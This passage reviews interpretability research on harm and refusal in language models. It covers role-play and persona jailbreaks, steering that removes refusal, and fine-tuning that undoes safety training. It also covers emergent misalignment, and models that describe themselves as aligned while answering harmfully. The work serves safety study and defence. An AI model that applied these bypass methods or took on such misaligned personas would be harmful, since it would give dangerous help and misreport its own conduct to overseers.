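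The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they became worse at following instructions and refused some harmless questions, including ones about finance. Extra refusals can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because it persisted when the models could not refuse.

Different kinds of harm share many of these weights. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one category, such as malware, after removing every example that overlapped with the category they would test. Pruning those weights also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The harm weights hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions. The way models produce harm therefore seems to vary less between categories than Zhao and colleagues found for the way models recognise it, though weights and activation directions are not directly comparable.

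The weights for harmful answers are easier to separate from useful ones in models with safety training. In pretrained models, the same reduction in harm generally came with a larger loss of general ability. Across successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, most of the early separation depended on refusal and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. Separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared only with preference training, the stage at which Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw the evil vector weaken in that model. Mistral 7B Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed no such separation. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training concentrates harmful generation in fewer weights, but acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could rule out the possibility that additional training of any kind has this effect.

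They also tested whether the pruned models still understood harm. At first the models often refused to say whether a request was harmful. When the researchers supplied the first words of the reply, the models could still largely identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Disabling refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact, so refusing and producing harm can each fail without the other. The tests counted a correct answer to a direct question as identification, and a harm score read from activations could behave differently.

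The knowledge needed for harmful answers also remained in the model after pruning. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored most of the lost ability, though some of the resulting answers looked like harmful advice but had no usable content. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers. A model with only those weights would not work, because writing a harmful answer also requires everything needed to write an ordinary one.

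The same method found a different set of weights behind emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. Removing these weights before fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice reduced misbehaviour on unrelated questions, while the models still learned the bad advice. Removing weights selected with one of the three subjects often also reduced misbehaviour after fine-tuning on another. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have the same effect, so a model's ability to comply with dangerous requests and its tendency to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning seem to depend on different weights.

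## What a persona does to recognised harm and to refusal

Researchers have used steering or role-play prompts to change a model's persona, then measured its refusals and activations. This tests whether the persona affects the harm the model recognises, its refusals, or both.

### Angles between persona, refusal and the Assistant Axis

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared a "compliant" persona direction, a refusal direction and a version of the Assistant Axis at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

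| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

All these cosines are small, but they are larger in magnitude than those with a random direction, which never exceeded 0.042. Against the $1/\sqrt{d}$ baseline, even −0.060 is 3.6 standard deviations from zero. With a stricter baseline, limited to the dimensions where activations vary most, all of them might fall within the range expected by chance.

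The last row tests one explanation of why activation capping worked, that the Assistant Axis points partly towards refusal. In these two models the overlap is slight and mostly has the opposite sign, so moving activations towards the assistant end of the axis would slightly lower the refusal score. This is evidence against the explanation in these two models, but not in the larger ones that Lu and colleagues capped. In Qwen the sign also changes across layers, with the cosine ranging from 0.078 to −0.089. Zhong and Li computed their axis from responses but their refusal direction from the last token of the prompt, so the difference in position may account for part of the angle.

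None of these numbers compares persona with recognised harm alone. The refusal direction here may carry both harm and refusal, and a small cosine with such a mixture can hide larger ones with its parts. Suppose the harm and refusal parts are perpendicular and equally long, and the Assistant Axis has cosines $c_h$ and $c_r$ with them. Its cosine with the mixture is then

$$\frac{c_h+c_r}{\sqrt2}$$

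A value of −0.118 would result if the Assistant Axis had a cosine of −0.083 with both harm and refusal, but also if it had a cosine of 0.10 with harm and −0.27 with refusal. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the axis with a harmfulness direction read at the end of the instruction. No published study seems to report that comparison.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

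Zhong and Li computed the persona direction from system prompts that told the model either to answer every question in full or to be evasive and refuse. The direction therefore contrasts answering with refusing, and involves no character like the pirate or the villain, so we might have expected its cosine with refusal to be much closer to −1. They also computed directions for eight other traits, such as hostile and patient, and showed that steering along them changed the tone of the answers. But they tested refusal with only this compliant direction, so the results may not apply to personas in general.

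Adding this direction cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 percent, and Qwen's from 69.0 to 31.9 percent. After this change, at least one of two automated classifiers flagged 42 percent of Llama's outputs as harmful, and 56 percent fell into a category that Zhong and Li call "degenerate".

The degenerate category includes any answer that has no stock refusal phrase and is not flagged as harmful. Zhong and Li describe such answers as typically incoherent or off topic, but some may be sensible and safe. Before any steering, 26 percent of Qwen's answers were already in this category, and both steered models answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. Lu and colleagues found that models steered towards the assistant often redirect a harmful question without refusing it, and such answers would count as degenerate here.

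The persona direction's cosine with refusal doesn't by itself rule out suppressing refusal by direct cancellation, although Zhong and Li argue that it does because it is so far from −1. Adding a vector of length $k$ along the persona direction to Llama's activations changes the refusal score by $-0.18k$, so a long enough vector can cancel the score despite the small overlap. None of Zhong and Li's eleven conditions added a random vector of the same length, so some of the drop in refusals could come from the size of the disturbance, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy.

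### Does the persona act late?

Zhong and Li's main claim is that persona "gates" refusal in the later layers, meaning that the model computes a refusal signal as usual, but the persona stops the model from turning that signal into a refusal. They tested this by adding the persona direction at one layer and projecting it out at the same layer or a nearby one.

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
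|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add persona direction | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add it, project it out two layers earlier | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Add it, project it out at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Add it, project it out two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Add it, project it out four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Add it, project out a random direction two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasise the recovery to 96.8 percent in Llama, but this mostly shows that undoing an edit undoes its effect. At that layer, the projection directly followed the addition. If $h$ is the activation, $\hat v$ the persona direction scaled to length one and $k$ the length of the added vector, then

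$$(h+k\hat v)-\big[(h+k\hat v)\cdot\hat v\big]\hat v=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$$

The added vector does not appear on the right-hand side, whatever its length, so the intervention only removes the model's own component along the persona direction. We can still conclude from the result that Llama refuses about as often without that component at that layer.

Projecting the direction out two layers before the vector was added was bound to fail, because the activations did not yet contain it. Zhong and Li count this failure as evidence that the effect is confined to a band of late layers, but only results from projections after that point can show when the persona acts.

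Projecting out the added vector two layers later is more informative, because the intervening layers had already processed it. This still restored Llama's refusals to 85.9 percent, while projecting out a random direction left them at 1.6 percent, so most of the effect must have arisen in later layers. Projecting the vector out after four layers restored only about half of the refusals, so the layers in between seem to matter a good deal.

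This is decent evidence that later layers turn the added persona vector into a loss of refusal. It can't show that personas act only in those layers, because a vector added at a late layer cannot affect earlier ones, while a persona in a system prompt is present from the first layer.

Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction while steering the persona. Llama's refusal rate was 65.5 percent when they added it at two late layers, but only 2.6 percent when they added it at an earlier layer. They conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed refusal. But the early addition may simply have damaged the output. One safety classifier flagged 98 percent of the resulting answers as unsafe, while another model's scores for harmful information averaged 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. These answers apparently contained neither refusals nor usable harmful content.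 Zhong and Li accept that early addition can cause a separate failure and base their main claim on the projections.

One of Zhong and Li's side results suggests that the steered models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction at a single late layer restored some refusals of harmful prompts but caused none on the 50 harmless questions, so some difference between the two kinds of request must have survived the steering. The harmless questions were very easy, though, such as how a refrigerator works, so this is weak evidence that the models still recognised harm. In their workshop abstract for *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, they make the milder claim that personas "can condition refusal", which their results support better.

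### The harm signal under role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used prompts instead of steering and measured activations at the request and just before the answer. They wrote four role-play framings, including an academic analysis and a military one, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. They paired each harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both into the same framings. This is close to the balanced design, in which role-play is present or absent and the request is harmful or benign.

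The harmful requests came from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Without role-play, the four models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 percent of them, depending on the model and benchmark. With role-play, average refusal rates fell to between 0 and 10.4 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues then divided the requests that a model refused without role-play into those it still refused with role-play and those it no longer refused.

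For each group, they subtracted the average activation on benign requests from the average on harmful ones. Call this difference $r$ without role-play and $\delta$ with it. Their score measures how much of the original difference remains:

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose $r$ is (4, 0). If role-play changes the difference to (3, 1), the score is 12/16, or 0.75, so three quarters of the original difference remains. If it changes to (1, 1), the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because it is zero in the original difference.

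Chowdhury and colleagues computed the score separately over the request tokens and over the template tokens that introduce the answer. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Benchmark and model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Answer start, refusal lost | Answer start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
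| AdvBench, Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| AdvBench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3 14B | 0.756 | – | 0.067 | – |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| HarmBench, Gemma 2 9B | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| HarmBench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3 14B | 0.876 | – | 0.091 | – |

Qwen3 has no scores for kept refusals because it refused none of the harmful requests under role-play. When allowed to reason before answering, it still complied with about 90 percent of them.

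When the model stopped refusing, 75 to 88 percent of the harmful–benign difference remained at the request. The scores were about the same when it kept refusing, and slightly lower in Gemma and Qwen 2.5. A weaker harm signal at the request therefore doesn't seem to explain which refusals were lost.

Much less of the difference remained at the start of the answer, especially where models stopped refusing. It shrank and changed direction. In Llama on AdvBench, the difference had 99 percent of its original length at the request and 29 percent at the start of the answer, and its cosine with its original direction fell from 0.81 to 0.47.

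The drop at the start of the answer partly reflects the change in the models' behaviour. Without role-play, the models refused all the harmful requests in these groups and answered most of the benign ones, so the original difference at that position includes the difference between refusing and answering. That part disappears once the models answer both kinds of request. The drop therefore doesn't show that information about harm has been lost there, and Chowdhury and colleagues caution against reading their measurements that way.

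The score at the request is also high partly because these models process text in order, so instructions placed after the request can't affect the activations on it. The persona and the opening of the scenario came before the request and could have changed those activations.

Another confound affected Llama and the Qwen models, whose plain prompts had a system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma's template doesn't allow system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and its scores show the same pattern. Some groups of kept refusals were also tiny, with as few as one request. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at the start of the answer without the smallest groups and with one shared reference for $r$. Scores were still 0.22 to 0.45 higher where refusal survived.

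### How much of this is persona?

A role-play jailbreak contains a scenario and answer instructions as well as persona text. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these three parts. In three of the models, harmful compliance averaged 13.9 percent for plain requests and 17.7 percent with the persona text alone. With the scenario and the instructions but no persona text, it averaged 65.8 percent, and adding the persona text raised it to 80.2 percent.

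The persona text therefore had little effect by itself and more in combination with the scenario and instructions. The loss of refusal has two possible explanations. The model may take on a harmful character only when the scenario and instructions support it, or the scenario and instructions may weaken refusal without changing the model's character much. Measuring the models' positions on the Assistant Axis under each combination would help distinguish these explanations, because a change of character should shift those positions.

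Personas can also cause refusals of harmless tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models sociodemographic personas and modelled the log-odds of a false refusal. The coefficient for a Black persona was 2.62, which means about 14 times the study's baseline odds, while the coefficient for a man was close to zero. The model mattered more than the persona, and the task also had a strong effect. Because the tests measured only behaviour, the study does not show whether the personas raised refusal directly or made a harmless task seem harmful, for instance by suggesting that the answer would involve stereotypes.

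### Restoring refusal under role-play

To test whether activations at the start of the answer affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and added back what role-play had removed. Their "repair" vector is $r-\delta$. In the earlier example, where $r$ is (4, 0) and $\delta$ is (1, 1), the repair vector is (3, −1). Adding it to the harmful activations restores the difference to (4, 0).

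With the best settings found, repair made Llama refuse every harmful request in these groups, under all four framings and on both benchmarks. Results for the other models varied more. On AdvBench, Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 100 percentage points under the historical framing but only 0.2 under the military one. Chowdhury and colleagues call these tests exploratory because they computed the vectors, chose the settings and measured the results on the same requests.

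A related edit, tested on new requests, shifted activations at the start of the answer towards their average for prompts without the scenario. The prompt itself still contained the scenario and the answer instructions. When the prompt had no persona text, the edit lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. With persona text, the effect was less consistent and disappeared in Qwen3.

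However, shifting the scenario activations also raised refusals of benign requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. If the edits had restored a link between recognised harm and refusal, the models should have kept answering benign requests. In Gemma especially, the edit seems to have made the model refuse almost regardless of whether a request was harmful. This is causal evidence that role-play changes activations that control refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues' term "safety relay" suggests that role-play breaks a link from recognised harm to refusal, which this evidence doesn't show.

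In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Giving these heads the outputs they had without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 points on new requests, and doing the same with random groups of heads didn't have this effect. The opposite swap raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so the heads can't account for the whole effect. They suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but the results also varied with the wording of the same instruction.

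### Framings that lower the harm signal

Other researchers have found that jailbreaks do weaken a model's representation of harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak in seven older chat models, including Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2. They used pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless questions to compute a harm direction at the last token of the instruction. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations on harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity.

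Larger reductions in the cosine didn't correspond to more effective jailbreaks. Poems and distracting extra tasks tended to lower it most, but they weren't the most successful attacks. In Qwen 1.5 14B, a prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant succeeded about 96 percent of the time with a relatively small reduction. This type of attack is the closest to a change of persona, and the result fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that a model can stop refusing while much of the harm signal remains.

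Two differences in measurement could explain part of the disagreement. First, a cosine can fall even when the harm signal stays the same. If an activation has 3 units along the harm direction and 4 perpendicular to it, its cosine with the harm direction is 0.6. If a long role-play prompt raises the perpendicular part to 8, the cosine falls to 0.35, but the projection onto the harm direction stays at 3.

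Second, Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken harmful requests with plain harmful ones. A jailbreak template might lower the scores of harmless requests by just as much, in which case the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Chowdhury and colleagues removed any such shared shift by comparing harmful and harmless requests inside the same framing. Their request scores were still below 1, so role-play weakened the harm signal somewhat in their data too.

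Ball and colleagues also ran a causal test. For each jailbreak, they computed a vector for the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that vector while the model processed other jailbreaks that had succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100 to about 2 percent. When they projected the harm direction out of the vectors before subtracting them, the success rate fell only to 48 percent. Much of the protection therefore came from the harm component. In MPT 7B, removing the harm component made almost no difference.

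They infer that suppressing the harm signal is a central mechanism in many jailbreaks, but not the only one. The steering result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The jailbreak vectors mostly point away from harm, so subtracting one strengthens the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues showed that strengthening this signal can make a model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting the vector could therefore make the model refuse even if the jailbreak had never lowered the harm signal.

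*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. The results suggest that the type of framing matters, and the paper reports a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Framing of the harmful request | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High |
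| Persona | High | Low |
| Rewording by another model | Low | High |
| Disguise as a coding task | Low | Low |

The persona row matches Chowdhury and colleagues' findings, and the low harm signal after rewording resembles what Zhao and colleagues found for persuasive rewordings. Reworded requests succeeded despite a high refusal signal, which is odd. Perhaps the signal wasn't high enough to cause a refusal, or this direction also represents something other than refusal. Each kind of framing was tested with only one attack, so another persona prompt might behave differently.

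Chua and colleagues then measured harm while the models wrote their answers, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens to find the directions. Answers to the persona and reworded prompts scored about as high on harm as other harmful answers, even though the reworded requests had scored low. Answers disguised as code scored lower. A model may therefore represent the harm in its answer even when it did not represent the harm in the request. The comparison is somewhat generous because it uses each group's score at the token where that score peaked.

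### The model's picture of the user

Harm can also depend on who is asking. A model may infer that a user is, for example, a curious student or a criminal. Researchers call this inferred character the user persona, which is different from the role the model plays.

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's representation of its user affects refusal, using Llama 2 13B and harmful requests reworded to be less blatant. Without intervention, the model answered 39 percent of the requests. Steering it away from representing the user as selfish raised the rate to 52 percent, while steering directly against refusal raised it only to about 42 percent. Written self-descriptions from the user worked much less well. Of the favourable ones, only a claim to be curious clearly increased the answer rate, perhaps because the model associates self-praise with untrustworthy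 users.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found evidence that the user persona changed how the model interpreted the request. They copied activations from the request into a new prompt about the user's motives and let the model complete it. Google DeepMind slides on the study include an example about selling products similar to well-known brands. When the model was steered towards an antisocial user persona, the completion included warnings about harmful or unethical activities and their legal consequences. Favourable user personas led to more charitable readings of dangerous requests.

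This suggests that a user persona can act before refusal, by changing how harmful the request seems. But the steering vector carries information about the user's character, and the copied activations may have included that information. The completion could then reflect the added vector more than a new interpretation of the request. A harm score computed from requests, with the user persona held fixed, would be a better test.

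According to *Who's asking?*, the direction of a user persona's steering vector is enough to predict its effect on refusal. The more recent *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies a small set of directions instead of a single one. Scores along these directions predicted whether a model would refuse individual prompts. Interventions along them changed the model's inferred profile of the user, but this is not evidence that they changed refusal.

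User personas are a difficult case for separability because a user's intent affects how harmful a request is. Someone who has announced a plan to poison a neighbour and asks about pesticides is making a more harmful request than a gardener who uses the same words. We'd want the harm signal to differ between them, so a signal that varies with the user may be working properly. Changing only the model's role doesn't make the same request from the same user any more or less dangerous, so a signal that varies with the role is probably not working properly.

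### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If a persona lowers refusal but leaves the harm signal in place, training might make the surviving signal trigger refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to do this. They fine-tuned small added matrices while keeping the original weights fixed. On harmful prompts, the main part of the training loss was

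$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction, and $m$ is a target. If $m = 0.3$ and a persona prompt has $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, the first term of the loss is zero and the second is 0.2, so training raises $p_{\text{ref}}$. On harmless prompts, the loss pushes both cosines to zero or below.

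The loss contains no term that makes one score depend on the other. It trains each score separately to be high on harmful prompts, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. They applied the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of answers, to catch requests whose harm becomes apparent only as the model writes its answer. Two further terms trained the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalised changes to its predictions on benign ones.

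| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Attack success: rewording | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Attack success: nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Attack success: code disguise | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

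The models' average scores on general ability hardly changed. Of these attacks, nested fiction is the closest to role-play. Chua and colleagues left the persona attack they analysed out of this comparison, but they report that training moved its activations into the region of plain harmful requests, where both signals are high.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also made the first three attacks succeed much less often, but it made the code disguise succeed more often, 45.5 percent of the time in Llama and 50.5 percent in Qwen. Llama also refused 23.9 percent of the harmless XSTest questions afterwards. HARC's advantage may come from the coupling loss or from the penalty on changed predictions, which the ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

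The weak result for code-disguised requests fits the explanation behind the method, since these requests produced little harm signal for the training to strengthen. HARC did better on them in Llama 3.1 70B, cutting their success rate from 68.8 to 24.2 percent.

Training with HARC also made the cosine between the harm and refusal directions much higher in the trained layers, and it remained higher in the layers after them. A modest amount of fine-tuning can therefore reduce the separation between recognised harm and refusal, which means that a model's architecture does not fix it. Chua and colleagues found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC's protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

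## Harmful behaviour and self-description in fine-tuned models

Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks with insecure solutions, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave such answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a broader set of 48, so the reported rates depend heavily on the questions.

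According to the persona account, which Marks and colleagues share, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character the model learned in pretraining, because that character makes those answers more probable. If this is right, a misaligned model should act like that character everywhere, including when it describes itself.

### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also made the model broadly misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

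They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the learned directions, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $f_i$ is how active direction $i$ is on the current token. Training keeps almost all the $f_i$ at zero. A direction together with its activity is called a latent, or feature. Unlike with a difference of means, the researcher gets the directions first and then works out what each represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

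Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder, which has 2.1 million latents, on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations from pretraining text. They compared each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest latent, number 10, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and also responded strongly to jailbreaks with instructions to adopt a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The latent's activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned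 one.

Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic characters in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents increased factual errors.

Evidence also comes from OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for incorrect answers. In its reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT", whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

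The texts that activate latent 10 don't show whether it represents a kind of speaker or a kind of speech, because morally questionable characters tend to say toxic things. Its response to persona jailbreaks suggests that it represents a kind of speaker, but those prompts usually lead up to a harmful request. A better test would use text in which a villain says something harmless, such as an honest recipe. The latent's effect on misalignment is also less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues selected the ten latents for having that effect. It is more informative that many of the ten turned out to represent characters or tones of voice, since they were not selected for that.

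Persona activity and harmful behaviour also didn't increase together. When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, latent 10 was already clearly more active, but the model's misalignment score was still zero.

### Training on a character

If a character drives emergent misalignment, training on an explicitly evil character should produce more of it than training on bad advice. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They had GPT-5 answer the same everyday questions about health, careers and cars as an evil assistant, as a flatterer and as a confident fabricator, with 6,000 answers for each character in each field. The models trained on the evil assistant's answers became broadly malicious and kept their scores on a general knowledge test. Models trained on incorrect advice lost some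 knowledge and showed almost no malice.

Su and colleagues then measured activations along an evil persona vector. Training on examples that moved activations further along this vector led to more evil behaviour. They also trained a model to be evil only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The further the activations for its answers lay along the vector, the more evil another model judged the answers to be.

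They conclude that character is a hidden variable that governs behaviour across tasks, though they acknowledge that the activation evidence is correlational. That evidence is also confounded, as is usual with evil persona vectors, because the speaker and the content become malicious together in both experiments.

Nadaf removed most of this confound. He had Qwen 2.5 14B write an answer under a neutral prompt, then fed that answer back to it after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations could only come from the description of the speaker. For each of four fields, he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets from different fields overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random sets of the same size.

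When Nadaf projected out these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while projecting out a random set of directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4 percent. A representation of the speaker, found with the text held constant, can therefore cause harmful answers.

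However, the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked learning to give bad advice at all, rather than just stopping bad advice from spreading from one subject to others. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, by contrast, still learned the bad advice but misbehaved less elsewhere. The projection result also comes from a single model, and because "reckless" is itself a trait defined by harm, it doesn't extend to a change of speaker from, say, an assistant to a pirate.

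### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff and colleagues found models in which persona and harmful behaviour seem to occur separately, unlike in the cases described so far. They put 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics to each of their six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o mini rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as harmful. To measure self-description, they showed the models 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a harmful AI system and one of a well-behaved system, and asked which system in each pair they resembled more. They later repeated this test with Llama 3.1 70B.

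| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Qwen: harmful at least once in ten runs | Llama: chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% |
| Security | 0% | 97% | 10% |
| Legal | 0% | 92% | 14% |

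(For the first three Qwen models, the table gives the range across all three.)

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models "coherent-persona" and the last three "inverted-persona". The security model gave harmful answers to more of the questions than any coherent-persona model did, yet it always identified with the well-behaved system.

The contrast is real but less extreme than these numbers suggest. Taking the worst of ten answers makes occasional harm look constant. If a model gave a harmful answer to each question 20 percent of the time, the chance of at least one in ten runs would be

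$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

By the same arithmetic, the security model's 97 percent could come from a rate of about 30 percent per answer, and the insecure code model's 65 percent from about 10 percent. The true averages would be higher if some questions were more likely than others to produce harmful answers. The self-description test exaggerates towards good behaviour, because each result is the majority choice over ten runs. A model that leaned only slightly towards the well-behaved description would count as choosing it every time.

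The gap between behaviour and self-description is smaller on a graded measure. Weckauff and colleagues asked the models to place themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), using four formats such as choosing a label or giving a number. The original Qwen averaged 0.04, and the three inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41. Fine-tuning therefore moved their self-description part of the way towards misaligned.

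Earlier work had found a close match between harm and self-description. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 15 models and found that harmful intentions had rank correlations of 0.90 with actual harmfulness and 0.89 with self-assessment. But the 15 included original and realigned models as well as misaligned ones. A correlation across such a mix can be high simply because harmless models rate themselves as harmless, even if the harmful models differ widely. In that study, models trained on wrong trivia answers rated their own misalignment at 0.90 on average, while those trained on insecure code rated theirs at 0.39.

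### Recognising and rating their own answers

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to produce. The three coherent models picked their own harmful answers 88 to 99 percent of the time, but their own harmless ones no more often than chance. The insecure code model instead picked 97 percent of its harmless answers and 14 percent of its harmful ones. The security and legal models followed the same pattern.

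The alternative was always the opposite of the real answer in harmfulness, so a model could produce the whole pattern by always picking the more harmful option, or always the less harmful one, without recognising anything it had written. The task is therefore closer to a second test of self-description, with sample answers in place of descriptions, than to independent support for the split. The results still show that the split isn't limited to the wording of the AI descriptions.

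When rating the harm in a particular answer, all six models, both coherent and inverted, rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high. A weak rater that stays near the middle of the scale would make the same errors, so they are weak evidence about any persona. Still, the ratings give no sign that the inverted models are worse than the coherent ones at recognising harm in a text.

The best evidence that self-description can change without a similar change in harmful behaviour comes from training in two stages. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on the financial, medical or sports advice. Compared with training on the advice alone, this raised the models' self-assessed misalignment but hardly changed how often they gave harmful answers. When the stages were reversed, both measures fell. The first result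 is a causal dissociation between self-description and harmful behaviour, and it occurred in the three kinds of model where the two otherwise agree.

### Two directions from two tasks

Weckauff and colleagues then asked whether the activations also keep harmful behaviour and self-assessment apart. For each fine-tuned model, at every eighth layer, they computed two differences of means:

$$d_{\text{harm}}=\mu_{\text{harmful answers}}-\mu_{\text{harmless answers}}$$

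$$d_{\text{self}}=\mu_{\text{rates itself misaligned}}-\mu_{\text{rates itself aligned}}$$

The first direction is computed from answers to the 350 questions, this time counting a rating of 3 as harmful, and the second from answers to the self-assessment questions. Both use activations averaged over all the tokens of an answer. In all six models, the cosine between the two directions was close to zero. Probes for each property worked well on their own task but did not reliably predict the other property. Weckauff and colleagues, who call the analysis preliminary, suggest that the models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, which might explain how the two can disagree.

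The cosine similarities can't explain why some models are coherent and others inverted, because they were near zero in both groups. Independent directions would allow harmful behaviour and self-description to disagree, but something else must determine whether they do.

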